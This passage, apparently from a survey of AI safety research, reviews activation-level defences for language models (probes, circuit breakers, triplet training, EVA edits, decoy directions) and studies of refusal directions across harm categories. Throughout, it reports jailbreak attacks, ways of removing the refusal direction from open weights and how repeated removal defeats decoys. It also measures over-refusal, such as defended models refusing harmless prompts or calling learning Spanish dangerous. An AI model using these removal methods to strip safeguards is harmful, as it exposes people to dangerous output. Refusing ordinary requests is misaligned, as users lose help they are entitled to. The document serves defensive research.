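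Probes can perform much worse on unfamiliar data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained several probes to recognise high-stakes conversations. Their detection scores ranged from 0.885 to 0.996 on familiar data, but all fell by 0.20 to 0.28 on a different dataset. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens did best there, at 0.774, and the two probes that used only the last token did worst, at about 0.69. Earlier researchers had reached about 0.96 on the same unfamiliar dataset with an attention probe on a 70-billion-parameter model, so model size may account for part of the drop. The two datasets also differed in more than one way, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from new subject matter and how much from new wording or format.

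## Defences that change the model's weights

Steering and probes protect a model only while its operator keeps them running. A developer can instead build the defence into the weights, so that every copy of the model has it and answers take no longer to produce. These methods still work through activations, because researchers decide how the activations on harmful text should change and then adjust the weights to produce that change.

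### Representation rerouting

Zou and colleagues train their defence, called circuit breakers, with a method named representation rerouting. It uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen as a reference, and the other gets low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to the existing weights.

The training text comes in two sets. For the circuit breaker set, Zou and colleagues had a model without safeguards write short harmful requests and answers in a wide range of categories, then removed any that closely resembled HarmBench's test behaviours. The retain set holds text on which the model should behave as before: ordinary conversations, prompts from XSTest and, for Llama-3, examples of refusals.

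For harmful text $x_s$, the rerouting loss compares the activations of the two copies:

$$L_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\cos\big(h_{\text{orig}}(x_s),\, h_{\text{new}}(x_s)\big)\Big)$$

The ReLU function replaces negative values with 0. If the original activation is $(3, 4)$ and the new one is $(4, 3)$, their cosine is 0.96 and training pushes them apart. If the new one is $(4, -3)$, the cosine is 0 and training stops pushing, so it pushes the activations toward a right angle rather than toward opposite directions. Zou and colleagues apply this loss at layers 10 and 20.

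For harmless text $x_r$, the retain loss is the distance between the two activations, so any change adds to it:

$$L_r = \big\lVert h_{\text{orig}}(x_r) - h_{\text{new}}(x_r) \big\rVert_2$$

The total loss combines the two with weights that change during training:

$$L = \alpha\Big(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\Big) L_s + \alpha \, \frac{t}{2T} \, L_r$$

Here $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the total number of steps. For Llama-3, $\alpha$ is 10 and $T$ is 150. The rerouting weight starts near 10 and falls to 5, while the retain weight rises from near 0 to 5. Training therefore focuses first on disrupting harmful activations, and by the end gives equal weight to preserving harmless ones. The whole run takes 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

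Harmful activations are harder to collect from a safety-trained model. If the training text includes a harmful request, the model may process what follows as something to refuse, and its activations will not resemble those behind a real harmful answer. Zou and colleagues therefore remove the request from some examples and keep only the answer. This imitates the model's state after a jailbreak has worked, when it is already writing harmful text. Adding training text that gets past the refusal mechanism lowered the average attack success rate on Llama-3 from 5.8% to 2.5% across six test conditions.

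The rerouting loss contains no target answer, so a rerouted model may not refuse. Under attack, it often begins a harmful answer and then switches to meaningless text. Zou and colleagues suggest adding a probe that detects this state and shows the user a proper message.

Tests reported in 2024 covered plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. Averaged over these ten conditions, rerouting lowered the attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B. One of the attacks pushes activations away from refusal. Its success rate on Llama-3 fell from 91.2% to 8.7%, so rerouting can evidently stop harmful answers even when refusal has failed. Scores on MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations out of ten, barely changed, with Llama-3's going from 8.05 to 8.00.

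Zou and colleagues limit these results to single-turn conversations, in which the user sends one message and the model answers it. They did not test conversations in which the user builds up to a harmful request over several messages.

### Targeting outputs instead of inputs

Zou and colleagues argue that a defence that targets harmful outputs does not need to anticipate the inputs that lead to them. People can phrase a request for a bomb recipe in endless ways, but the recipes have much in common. If the model cannot sustain the activations needed to write a recipe, the wording of the jailbreak should not matter. A developer would then need only "coverage of a well defined set of such outputs".

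Their tests offer some support. Rerouting lowered the success rates of all nine attacks, none of which appeared in the training data. The researchers also extended the method to a model that reads images and a model that operates software tools. Manipulated images obtained harmful answers to 91.0% of requests before rerouting and 14.3% after. Rerouting also reduced the tool-using model's compliance with harmful requests from 82% to 14% when the researchers forced it to begin its response with a tool call. However, both models needed additional training examples of the relevant kind, so the researchers did not assume that covering text outputs was enough.

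The argument relies on a developer being able to list the harmful outputs, or at least a representative sample, which is easier for some harms than for others. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever receives them, but a false news report can have the same style and structure as a true one. A message that isolates a vulnerable person from their family might be reasonable advice to someone else. Zou and colleagues restrict their claim to content that a model should never produce, and their image tests left out financial and legal advice, where the harm comes from possible errors in the answer. They also found that protection against a category of harm depended largely on how close it was to the training data in the circuit breaker set.

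### Training with triplets

Rerouting moves harmful activations away from their original direction without specifying where they should go. Simko, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, supply a destination. Contrastive learning trains a model to place similar items close together and dissimilar ones far apart, and they use a common version called the triplet loss:

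$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(d(a, p) - d(a, n) + m\big)$$

The anchor $a$ is the activation that training adjusts. The positive $p$ is something it should be near, the negative $n$ is something it should be far from, and $d$ measures distance. The loss is 0 when the anchor is closer to the positive than to the negative by at least the margin $m$. With a margin of 4, an anchor at a distance of 2 from the positive and 5 from the negative has a loss of 1. If its distance from the negative increases to 6, the loss falls to 0.

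For harmful text, the triplet loss pushes the new model's activation away from the original model's activation on the same text and pulls it towards the average of the new activations on all the harmful texts in the training batch. Moving and clustering the harmful activations in this way makes detailed harmful answers harder to produce. For harmless text, the loss keeps the new activation close to the original one and away from the harmful average. A further term keeps the model's next-token probabilities on harmless text close to the original ones. Simko and colleagues show that rerouting is a simplified case of this loss that doesn't cluster harmful activations or separate them from harmless ones.

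The researchers also train a version against harder examples. During training, a small attack module inside the model alters its activations to produce harmful answers, and they retrain the module periodically as the model changes. The module addresses the same problem that led Zou and colleagues to remove harmful requests, which is that plain requests mostly produce activations associated with refusal.

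The measured benefit depends on the judge. On Llama-3-8B, Simko and colleagues attacked the model's numerical input directly, trying six configurations for each of 41 harmful behaviours and keeping the most harmful result. The number of behaviours for which the attack succeeded was:

| Defence | StrongREJECT judge | HarmBench judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 of 41 | 41 of 41 |
| Rerouting | 12 of 41 | 37 of 41 |
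| Triplet training | 5 of 41 | 27 of 41 |
| Triplet training with attack module | 2 of 41 | 31 of 41 |

Simko and colleagues attribute the gap to the HarmBench judge, which tends to classify an answer by its opening words even if the rest is nonsense. Triplet training scores better than rerouting under both judges, but the attack module helps under only one of them. The sample is small, and the defended Mistral model remained more vulnerable than Llama. Training with the attack module takes up to 12 hours on one high-end processor, compared with 20 minutes for rerouting.

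### Damage that capability tests can miss

A method that disrupts activations on harmful text can also disrupt answers to harmless questions. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, found that the usual tests can fail to show this. They compared Zou and colleagues' released version of the rerouted Llama-3-8B with their own retraining of it from the official recipe. On MT-Bench, the undefended model scored 6.44, the released version 7.20 and the retrained version 6.24.

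The released model's apparent improvement was an artefact. The model came with a changed setting for the marker that ends an answer, and it often failed to stop. In 120 of 160 answers, it went on to generate further turns of conversation. The judge, another copy of Llama-3-8B, seems to have rated longer answers as more thorough. On one coding question, the undefended and released models wrote identical code, but the undefended model scored 5 and the released model, whose answer continued with praise for itself, scored 9. None of the retrained model's answers ran on in this way. Zou and colleagues' own MT-Bench scores show no such gain, so the distortion probably depends on the judge.

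More seriously, the retrained model garbled 77.1% of its answers when Wertheizer and colleagues gave it harmless prompts from OR-Bench that resemble harmful ones. Its refusal rate on the same benchmark fell by 48.6 percentage points, presumably because garbled text does not count as a refusal. A study that measured only refusals would have shown a large improvement. Their main results give a garbling rate of 22.1% for a rerouted Mistral, but a list of examples in the same paper gives 83.1%. Triplet training garbled 28.4% of answers on Llama-3 and 33.6% on Mistral. Wertheizer and colleagues developed a competing defence and used unusually difficult prompts, so these figures do not show how often the models would garble answers in ordinary conversations.

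The competing defence, AnchorRep, is meant to stop jailbreaks that attackers develop on one model and use on another. Wertheizer and colleagues found that, within a model family, such jailbreaks worked more often between models with similar activations. They therefore train a model to organise harmful prompts differently from a second, frozen model. The two models' activations may have different numbers of dimensions, so the training loss compares which prompts each model represents as alike. Other terms in the loss push activations for harmful prompts toward a refusal direction and keep those for harmless prompts in place.

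With only 30 harmful training prompts, AnchorRep cut the success rate of transferred jailbreaks on Mistral from 36% to about 1%, and garbled none of the answers to harmless OR-Bench prompts. Defended models often answered jailbreaks with fluent text that contained no usable information, such as a description of an impossible mind-reading device. Automatic judges flagged some of these answers as harmful, and the researchers manually reclassified them as harmless, so the low rates depend partly on the researchers' judgement. The defence was much weaker against attacks that directly changed the model's numerical input, which succeeded 86% of the time on Qwen-1.5-14B with the defence and 90% without it.

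### Editing a layer to retrieve a refusal

EVA calculates a change to the weights with a formula instead of reaching it through many training steps. It treats the MLP in each layer as a memory. In the gated design common in recent models, the MLP computes

$$k = \sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\, x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\, x), \qquad v = W_{\text{down}}\, k$$

Here $x$ is the activation that enters the MLP, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The pattern $k$ acts as a key that retrieves the value $v$, which the MLP adds to the residual stream. On this view, a jailbreak works because a harmful key retrieves a value that leads to compliance. In *EVA*, Wang and colleagues change $W_{\text{down}}$ so that the same key retrieves a value that leads to refusal.

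They begin by having GPT-4o pick out the word that carries a request's harmful intent, such as "hack". They place the word in a variety of harmful sentences and average its keys, so that the result depends less on context. With the weights frozen, they then search for a value that makes the model say it can't assist, while changing its output on harmless text as little as possible. Finally, they update the weights:

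$$\hat{W} = W + R K^{\top} \big(C + K K^{\top}\big)^{-1}, \qquad R = V - W K$$

The columns of $K$ are the harmful keys and the columns of $V$ are the refusal values, so $R$ is the gap between what the keys retrieve now and what they should retrieve. The matrix $C$ is computed from keys for Wikipedia text and measures how heavily ordinary text uses each direction.

If there is one harmful key of length 3 and $C$ is 1 along its direction, the edit moves the retrieved value 9/(1 + 9), or 90%, of the way to the refusal. If ordinary text used that direction heavily and $C$ were 81, the edit would move it only 10% of the way. The formula thus protects existing knowledge but weakens edits wherever harmful and harmless keys overlap. EVA spreads the change over several layers, with smaller updates in the lower ones.

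Wang and colleagues tested EVA with three automated attacks on four sets of harmful requests. EVA reduced the average attack success rate from 82.1% to 6.8% on Vicuna-7B and from 63.4% to 1.2% on Qwen2.5-7B. When they developed the attacks afresh against the edited models, the rates rose to 11.2% and 11.3% respectively. Vicuna's MT-Bench score was 6.77 before editing and 6.84 after, whereas rerouting lowered it to 5.25.

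In principle, the method works best when a harmful request contains a word that signals harm. Wang and colleagues report that edits for one harm category also lowered attack success in others, but all their categories come from HarmBench, whose requests mostly state their aims plainly. A manipulative message to a lonely person may contain no such word. Tying the edit to individual words could also cause over-refusal, for example when someone asks how to recover a hacked account. Wang and colleagues measured the text models' usefulness with MT-Bench and seven language tasks, which were not designed to detect over-refusal.

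### Defending models with public weights

Anyone can remove refusal from a model whose weights are public. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) cites an audit that found over 8,600 models modified this way in public repositories. Many removal tools estimate the refusal direction from a difference-in-means contrast, as Arditi and colleagues did. Decoy Direction Optimization corrupts this estimate.

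It takes over a few MLP neurons with little influence on the model's output. Each one measures how far the current activation lies along the refusal direction, a quantity written $a$, and then adds a decoy to the residual stream:

$$\delta = s \, \beta a^2 \, \sigma(\beta a) \, u$$

The vector $u$ is at right angles to the refusal direction, $s$ and $\beta$ set the strength, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When $a$ is strongly negative, the decoy is close to zero. When $a$ is large and positive, as on harmful prompts, the decoy grows roughly with the square of $a$.

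If harmful and harmless prompts originally differ by 4 along the refusal direction, and the decoy adds a difference of 40 along another, the contrast becomes $(4, 40)$. Its length is about 40.2, and its cosine with the refusal direction is about 0.1. Muhamed and colleagues prove more generally that the stronger the decoy is relative to the rest of the contrast, the less the estimated direction can overlap with the refusal direction.

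However, refusal may not survive even when the overlap is small. If every harmful activation contained exactly $(4, 40)$, removing the estimated direction would delete all of it, including the 4. Because a large decoy is not enough, Muhamed and colleagues train the decoy directions against a simulated removal attempt, so that the model's output changes as little as possible when someone removes the estimated direction. Other training terms preserve refusals of harmful prompts and normal answers to harmless ones. On Llama-3-8B, randomly chosen decoys without this training lowered the attack success rate only from 85.1% to 72.3%, while trained decoys lowered it to 1.8%.

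The original weights stay frozen during training, and the researchers then write the decoys into the chosen neurons. One run takes about two minutes on a single processor, although each new model needs several runs to find good settings. The defence kept the attack success rate below 10% on all six model families in the main comparison. Muhamed and colleagues also tested the earlier retraining methods on Llama-3-8B, with attack success rates averaged over three judges:

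| Defence | Plain harmful requests | Refusal direction removed | Automated weight editing | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 94.8% |
| Rerouting | 11.3% | 1.1% | 24.0% | 95.6% |
| Triplet training | 0.0% | 18.1% | 0.0% (output degraded) | 98.0% |
| Triplet training with attack module | 25.6% | 7.7% | 30.0% (output degraded) | 96.8% |
| Decoys | 0.4% | 1.8% | 18.0% | 91.6% |

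The rerouted model complied with more plain harmful requests than the undefended one, the reverse of what Zou and colleagues had found. The two studies used different judges, and judges wrongly labelling incoherent text as harmful might explain part of the difference. The XSTest score for rerouting is also hard to interpret, because rerouting's retain set included XSTest prompts. Rerouting was less reliable on other models. After the refusal direction was removed, attacks succeeded 77.6% of the time on a rerouted Qwen3-8B and 65.0% on a rerouted Gemma-2-9B, compared with 8.0% and 0.0% with decoys.

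Decoys are much weaker against an attacker who estimates the direction again after each removal. Over eight rounds, the attacker's highest success rate was 65% with decoys, 75% with rerouting and 58% with the best retraining method in the comparison. A developer can prepare for repeated removals by using several decoys, but must then divide a fixed amount of strength among them. Dividing it evenly among four makes each half as strong, which weakens protection against a single removal.

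Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker does no further training and has no copy of the model from before the decoys were added. These are strong assumptions, because Qi and colleagues found that a little further training can undo refusals, and a hosting site that adds decoys to a popular model cannot recall original copies that people have already downloaded. The decoys also depend on the model's existing refusal direction. They can make that refusal harder to remove, but they offer little protection against a kind of harm that does not activate that direction.

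## Measurements of activations: whether harm categories share a direction

If weapons requests and fraud requests change a model's activations in the same way, a defence built on one has a good chance of covering the other. Researchers check for this similarity by computing a separate direction for each kind of harm, usually by difference-in-means, and comparing the directions. They need only prompts and access to the activations, so a single experiment can include dozens of categories. However, these measurements don't directly show how the model will respond to a request, which is what a developer needs to know.

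### Directions for eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal, using prompts from four public datasets. Six kinds concern safety or content policy: hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice, and two general collections of unsafe requests. Four are unrelated to harm: requests for something the model can't do, requests that treat it as a person, incomplete requests, and requests with no determinate answer. Joad and colleagues call the eleventh kind over-refusal, although they computed its direction by contrasting the unsafe prompts in XSTest with the safe ones.

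For each kind, they contrasted 32 prompts that the model should not simply answer with 32 harmless ones. They describe the typical cosine between two of the resulting directions as 0.4 to 0.6, with several pairs close to a right angle. But that range includes comparisons between safety refusals and refusals of, say, an unfinished question. The harm categories are much closer to one another, as these cosines from Gemma-2-9B-IT show:

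| | Hate speech | Help with crimes | Inappropriate topics | Unqualified advice | Incomplete requests | Treating the model as a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 1 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Help with crimes | 0.92 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Unqualified advice | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

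A clustering algorithm split the eleven directions into a safety group and a group for the four kinds unrelated to harm. Directions within the safety group still differ by more than resampling would explain. When Joad and colleagues recomputed a category's direction from fresh samples of 32 prompts, the cosine between the old and new versions averaged 0.98 to 0.99 for these four harm categories, which is an angle of roughly 10 degrees. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes are about 24 degrees apart.

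Some of the similarity may come from the dataset. All four harm categories in the table come from SorryBench, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. The two general collections of unsafe requests come from two other datasets, and their directions have a cosine of only 0.66. Two different harms from one dataset can therefore have more similar directions than two broad mixtures of harms from different datasets.

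Joad and colleagues also checked whether the directions reflect only subject matter. They labelled every prompt with one of 18 subjects and found that each kind of refusal covered many subjects. They then rewrote prompts to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal, and rebuilt the directions. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, the number of steered refusals that cited those limits rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Of the other five rewrites, three had smaller effects and two had none. The directions therefore seem to at least partly reflect the reason for refusing.

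### Steering along different directions

Joad and colleagues then steered Gemma with each direction separately on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. At the steering strength used for their main results, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the harmless ones. They conclude that all eleven directions act as a single control over how readily the model refuses.

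A model that refuses nearly everything leaves little room for directions to differ, so the results at lower strengths are more informative. Each cell gives the share of harmful prompts refused, then the share of harmless prompts refused:

| Direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 94%, 22% | 98%, 65% | 100%, 100% |
| Help with crimes | 95%, 22% | 98%, 66% | 100%, 100% |
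| Inappropriate topics | 93%, 21% | 99%, 60% | 100%, 99% |
| Unqualified advice | 94%, 29% | 98%, 82% | 100%, 100% |
| Treating the model as a person | 95%, 24% | 95%, 38% | 100%, 66% |
| Incomplete requests | 94%, 20% | 92%, 38% | 94%, 47% |

At strength 30, over-refusal ranges from 38% to 82% depending on the direction. But the directions produce similar trade-offs at different strengths. Steering at strength 60 with the direction for requests that treat the model as a person gives almost the same two rates as steering at strength 30 with the direction for help with crimes. The absolute rates are less trustworthy than these comparisons, because Joad and colleagues assembled the test set so that the unsteered model would refuse half of the harmless prompts, and they don't explain why weak steering toward refusal reduced that share to between 20% and 29%.

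The harmful test prompts also form a single pool. The experiment shows that the hate speech direction makes Gemma refuse harmful requests in general, but measuring whether it stops fraud as reliably as hate speech would require a separate score for each category.

Removing a direction has a different effect from adding one. On Gemma, deleting any single category's direction unblocked at most 14% of the harmful prompts that the model had refused. Deleting a direction built from three prompts from every category unblocked 46% on average over five random selections of prompts. The model evidently has several partly separate ways to arrive at a refusal, and activating any one of them is enough to make it refuse.

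The choice of direction had a clearer effect on the wording. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with the direction for unsupported requests, every refusal cited the model's own limits, even when the user had asked for something harmful. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of the responses treated the request as unclear. All the safety directions produced mostly refusals on grounds of safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where even the direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced safety refusals in 48% of cases, more than any other kind.

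Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, measured this change of wording using a request the model already refuses. They asked Gemma-2-9B-IT to reveal its hidden instructions and added to its activations a direction computed from requests about drugs and weapons. Words and phrases from a list about danger and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.16 for random directions of the same size. The model still refused more than 80% of the time. In a related test, they amplified internal features associated with harmful content while asking the model harmless questions. The model called learning Spanish "potentially dangerous" in one refusal, and it refused 16% of the questions overall.

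Khindkar and Povarova found a cosine of 0.25 between the direction for harmful content and the direction for questions about the model itself. They fitted each direction on only ten prompts. They also treated all harmful content as one category, so the cosine doesn't show whether fraud and weapons share a direction. Their experiment does make it plausible that a model could refuse a fraud request in language suited to violence. Such a refusal would confuse the user, but most benchmarks would count it as a success.

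### How similar directions can still separate categories

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, used a finer division of harm. They trained 55 linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each subcategory in a dataset called CatQA, such as employment scams, weapons and racial hate. To find out how many dimensions the probes' 55 directions occupy, they computed the effective rank $K$, which is the smallest $m$ for which

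$$\sigma_1^2 + \cdots + \sigma_m^2 \;\ge\; \tau \left(\sigma_1^2 + \cdots + \sigma_n^2\right)$$

The singular values $\sigma_k$, sorted from largest to smallest, measure how far the set of directions extends along each of $n$ perpendicular axes. The effective rank $K$ is the number of axes needed to account for a share $\tau$ of the total. With $\tau$ at 95%, $K$ was 1 in every layer but one, so in those layers the 55 directions nearly lie along a single line.

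A model can distinguish between harms even when their directions are this similar. Suppose the direction for fraud is $(5, 1)$ and the direction for weapons is $(5, -1)$. Their cosine is 24/26, or about 0.92, the figure Joad and colleagues found for hate speech and crime. The first axis accounts for 50/52 of the total squared length, or 96%, so the effective rank is 1. But a probe could still tell the two apart using only the second number, which is positive for fraud and negative for weapons.

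Real activations carry information about which category of harm a prompt involves. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier to identify ten categories of harm from a single activation in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, taken at the last token of the prompt. All the prompts were harmful, so the classifier could not rely on a general sign of danger to tell the categories apart. Its AUROC on 982 test prompts averaged 0.937, ranging from 0.889 for harassment to 0.972 for hate. A control with shuffled labels scored 0.497, no better than guessing.

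The average was already 0.903 after the first of the model's 28 layers, which does little more than gather information from nearby words. Much of the signal probably comes from vocabulary, since requests about drugs tend to name drugs. A classifier that depends on such words could fail on a request that avoids them.

The single line found by Shah and colleagues may also not represent harm alone. Each probe was trained on ten harmful prompts from CatQA and ten harmless instructions from Alpaca, so any difference in style between the two datasets would push all 55 probes in the same direction. When the researchers listed the words that most strongly activated the weapons probe in one layer and the data theft probe in another, nine of the top ten were the same, including "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman".

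The probes' accuracy averaged 0.90 on held-out prompts from the original datasets. It fell to 0.65 when the researchers combined the probes and tested them on HarmBench requests and school maths problems. The researchers also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a second set of probes on what was left. The second set was also highly accurate, so the information that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones isn't confined to the directions the first probes used.

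Steering activations away from the shared direction nevertheless made responses safer. On 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark, the best setting raised the share of safe responses from 89% to 100%, with slightly worse performance on general exam questions. Against one automated jailbreak, steering lowered the attack success rate from 94% to 50%. Neither result is broken down by harm category.

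### A shared core with category-specific features

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to look inside these directions. Joad and colleagues ranked each autoencoder feature $j$ by how much more often it was active on harmful prompts that the model refused than on harmless prompts that it answered:

$$\Delta_j = f_j(\text{refused}) - f_j(\text{answered})$$

A feature that is active on 28 of 32 refused prompts and 4 of 32 answered ones scores 0.875 − 0.125, or 0.75. The researchers took the ten highest-scoring features for each kind of refusal and averaged their directions. Steering with that average raised both refusal and over-refusal, much as the original directions had. They also rebuilt each original direction from its highest-ranked features, and the rebuilt directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals.

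In their account, all kinds of refusal share a core of features, and more specialised features account for the differences. Each direction is a different mixture that includes the core, so steering with any of them causes refusals, while the specialised features affect the wording. Among the specialised features, those for hate speech responded to harassment and veiled threats, and those for crime responded to requests for criminal instructions.

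The measured overlap is very large, but it may exaggerate the core that the categories share. Joad and colleagues compared the 1,000 highest-ranked features for each kind of refusal. In the middle layer they examined, any two of the four SorryBench categories had at least 951 in common. However, Khindkar and Povarova report that only about 91 features are active at once in a similar autoencoder for the same layer of the same model. A list of 1,000 therefore probably includes many features that hardly differ between refused and answered prompts, and two categories could have these in common even if their refusals work by different mechanisms.

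The features' names may also mislead, because a feature that looks like a detector for one harm may respond to something broader. Joad and colleagues had GPT-4 describe each feature from the prompts that activated it most. GPT-4 labelled one feature "Malware and doxxing requests" on crime prompts and "Translate/Transcribe Attached Media" on prompts that the model lacked the ability to handle.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the roles of shared and category-specific features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B by suppressing them. They used seven CatQA categories in which the models refused more than 80% of requests. For each category, they found the 20 features that most influenced refusal. Seven features appeared in all seven lists for Gemma, and ten did for Llama.

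Suppressing the shared features made the models answer harmful requests far more often than suppressing the specific ones did, even when the specific features came from the same category as the requests. On Llama, suppressing the specific features alone had little effect. Yeo and colleagues suggest that specific features represent harmful subjects, such as violence or drugs, and activate the shared features, which then cause the refusal. In support of this, suppressing the specific features reduced the activity of the shared ones by 48% on Gemma and 51% on Llama, compared with 5% and 19% when random features were suppressed.

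If this account is right, a model can recognise harms in different ways and refuse them in the same way. It would then fail to refuse a request if it lacked a feature for that harm, or if the feature was only weakly connected to the shared ones. But the method favours shared features, because Yeo and colleagues began with features whose directions were close to the overall refusal direction. They also left out the four categories that the models refused less often, where weak connections would be easiest to find.

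### Harm and refusal as separate directions

A study by researchers who did not develop AdaSteer supports the idea that a model first recognises harm and then refuses. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Jiachen Zhao, Huang and colleagues computed a harm direction at the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction from the later tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. Adding the harm direction could make a model judge a harmless instruction to be harmful, while adding the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without changing that judgement. They also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harm signal largely intact, and built a detector, Latent Guard, that uses the harm signal.

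Reblitz-Richardson's *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a similar separation in OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, with a cosine of 0.16 between the two signals. The evidence that the harm direction controls judgement varies between models. Adding the direction reversed 33% of judgements on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. It appeared to reverse 23% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but reversed none when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test with better control over how strongly the direction was added.

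How much of the harm signal survives a jailbreak also depends on the model. Yeo and colleagues compared disguised harmful requests with plain versions of the same requests. When the disguise worked on Llama, activity in the refusal features was 40% lower than for the plain version, but activity in the harm features was only 10% lower. On Gemma, the reductions were 73% and 49%. A monitor that uses the harm features would therefore lose less of its signal on Llama than on Gemma.

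Reblitz-Richardson's main experiment asks how much of a model's moral understanding affects its refusals. It uses OLMo-3-7B, whose developers have released checkpoints from throughout its training. Reblitz-Richardson first found a small set of directions that separate moral from neutral text, then assembled 42 pairs of closely matched requests that lead the model to opposite moral judgements. Copying activations from one request to its twin changes both the model's moral judgement and its tendency to refuse. The experiment restricts the copy to some of the moral directions and measures how much of the full effect remains:

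| Moral directions copied | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

The effect on judgement kept growing as the copy included more moral content, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three directions. Copying a single harm direction produced 33% of the full effect on refusal, about as much as copying any number of moral directions did. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on a narrow signal of harm and not on most of what the model represents about right and wrong. The unused part is therefore general moral content, and the experiment doesn't show that the model recognises particular harms but fails to act on them.

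The result is tentative. The levelling-off appeared in two separate batches of pairs, but the 95% interval for the difference between judgement and refusal runs from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. OLMo also refuses unusually few requests, declining about 17% of the most severe ones in one test. On Llama-3.1-8B, moral content had at least as strong an effect on refusal (85%) as on judgement (79%). There were too few data on Qwen2.5-7B to draw a conclusion, and the evidence for GPT-OSS is only correlational.

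Where the finding does hold, it suggests that a defence might miss harms that the model represents as wrong but that don't produce the signal that triggers refusal. A message designed to isolate someone from their friends could be one example. A steering defence that works by amplifying the refusal signal would have little signal to amplify in such a case. Reblitz-Richardson did not compare harm categories, so this remains a prediction.

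### From similar directions to coverage

The cosine between two categories is an imperfect estimate of how well a defence will transfer between them, partly because transfer can be better in one direction than the other, while a cosine is the same in both. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals of unsafe requests with refusals of questions that the model can't answer. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In a typical set, one prompt asks for private information about a real person, another asks for the same information about an invented person, and the other two are harmless counterparts that the model should answer.

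Across six models, the directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where they were most alike. A probe trained on safety refusals was 81% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Poor training doesn't explain the gap, because the knowledge probes were about 95% accurate on knowledge refusals. They may have learned a simple cue, such as an unfamiliar name, that doesn't help with unsafe requests.

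Fraud and weapons requests are more alike than unsafe and unanswerable requests, so the gap between them may be smaller. But the same thing could happen if a probe trained on weapons requests learned to recognise the names of weapons. A developer would then see excellent results on weapons but get little protection against fraud, even though the two categories have similar directions.

Directions can differ and still transfer well. The directions for hate speech and for incomplete requests have a cosine of only 0.42, yet steering with either makes Gemma refuse harmful requests. A model's later layers can turn quite different activations into the same behaviour, and comparing directions in one layer doesn't reveal this.

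Even if the category of harm can be read from a model's activations, the model may not refuse the request. In the example with $(5, 1)$ and $(5, -1)$, the second number identifies the kind of harm. If the model refuses only when the first number exceeds 4, it would answer a request involving a new kind of harm at $(2, 6)$, even though that kind would be easy to identify. The refusals that Howard and colleagues recorded were almost identical across categories. Of the 91 refusals that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave to one set of harmful prompts, 87 began "I'm sorry, but I". The category could be read from the activations, but the researchers did not test whether it affected the decision to refuse.

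These results suggest that the push toward refusal in a steering defence transfers easily between harm categories, since a vector from almost any category works. Recognising when to push is harder, because it depends on a probe or condition that may have learned clues specific to its training data. Conditional methods such as CAST and CAM-Steer, and monitors that use probes, would therefore benefit most from training examples in every category.

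### Whether directions correspond to concepts

All of this research treats a "harm direction" or a "fraud direction" as having a fixed meaning. This assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents concepts as directions in activation space. Under this hypothesis, a model should represent a combination of concepts by adding their directions, and a stronger presence of a concept by moving further along its direction.

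In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) presents a counterexample to each part. In one experiment, one steering vector produced four unrelated behaviours when Hewitt added it at four strengths. In another, two vectors each produced their own behaviour, but their sum produced a third behaviour unrelated to either. If a vector's effect can change completely with its strength, a label such as "refusal direction" is accurate only for the strengths tested.

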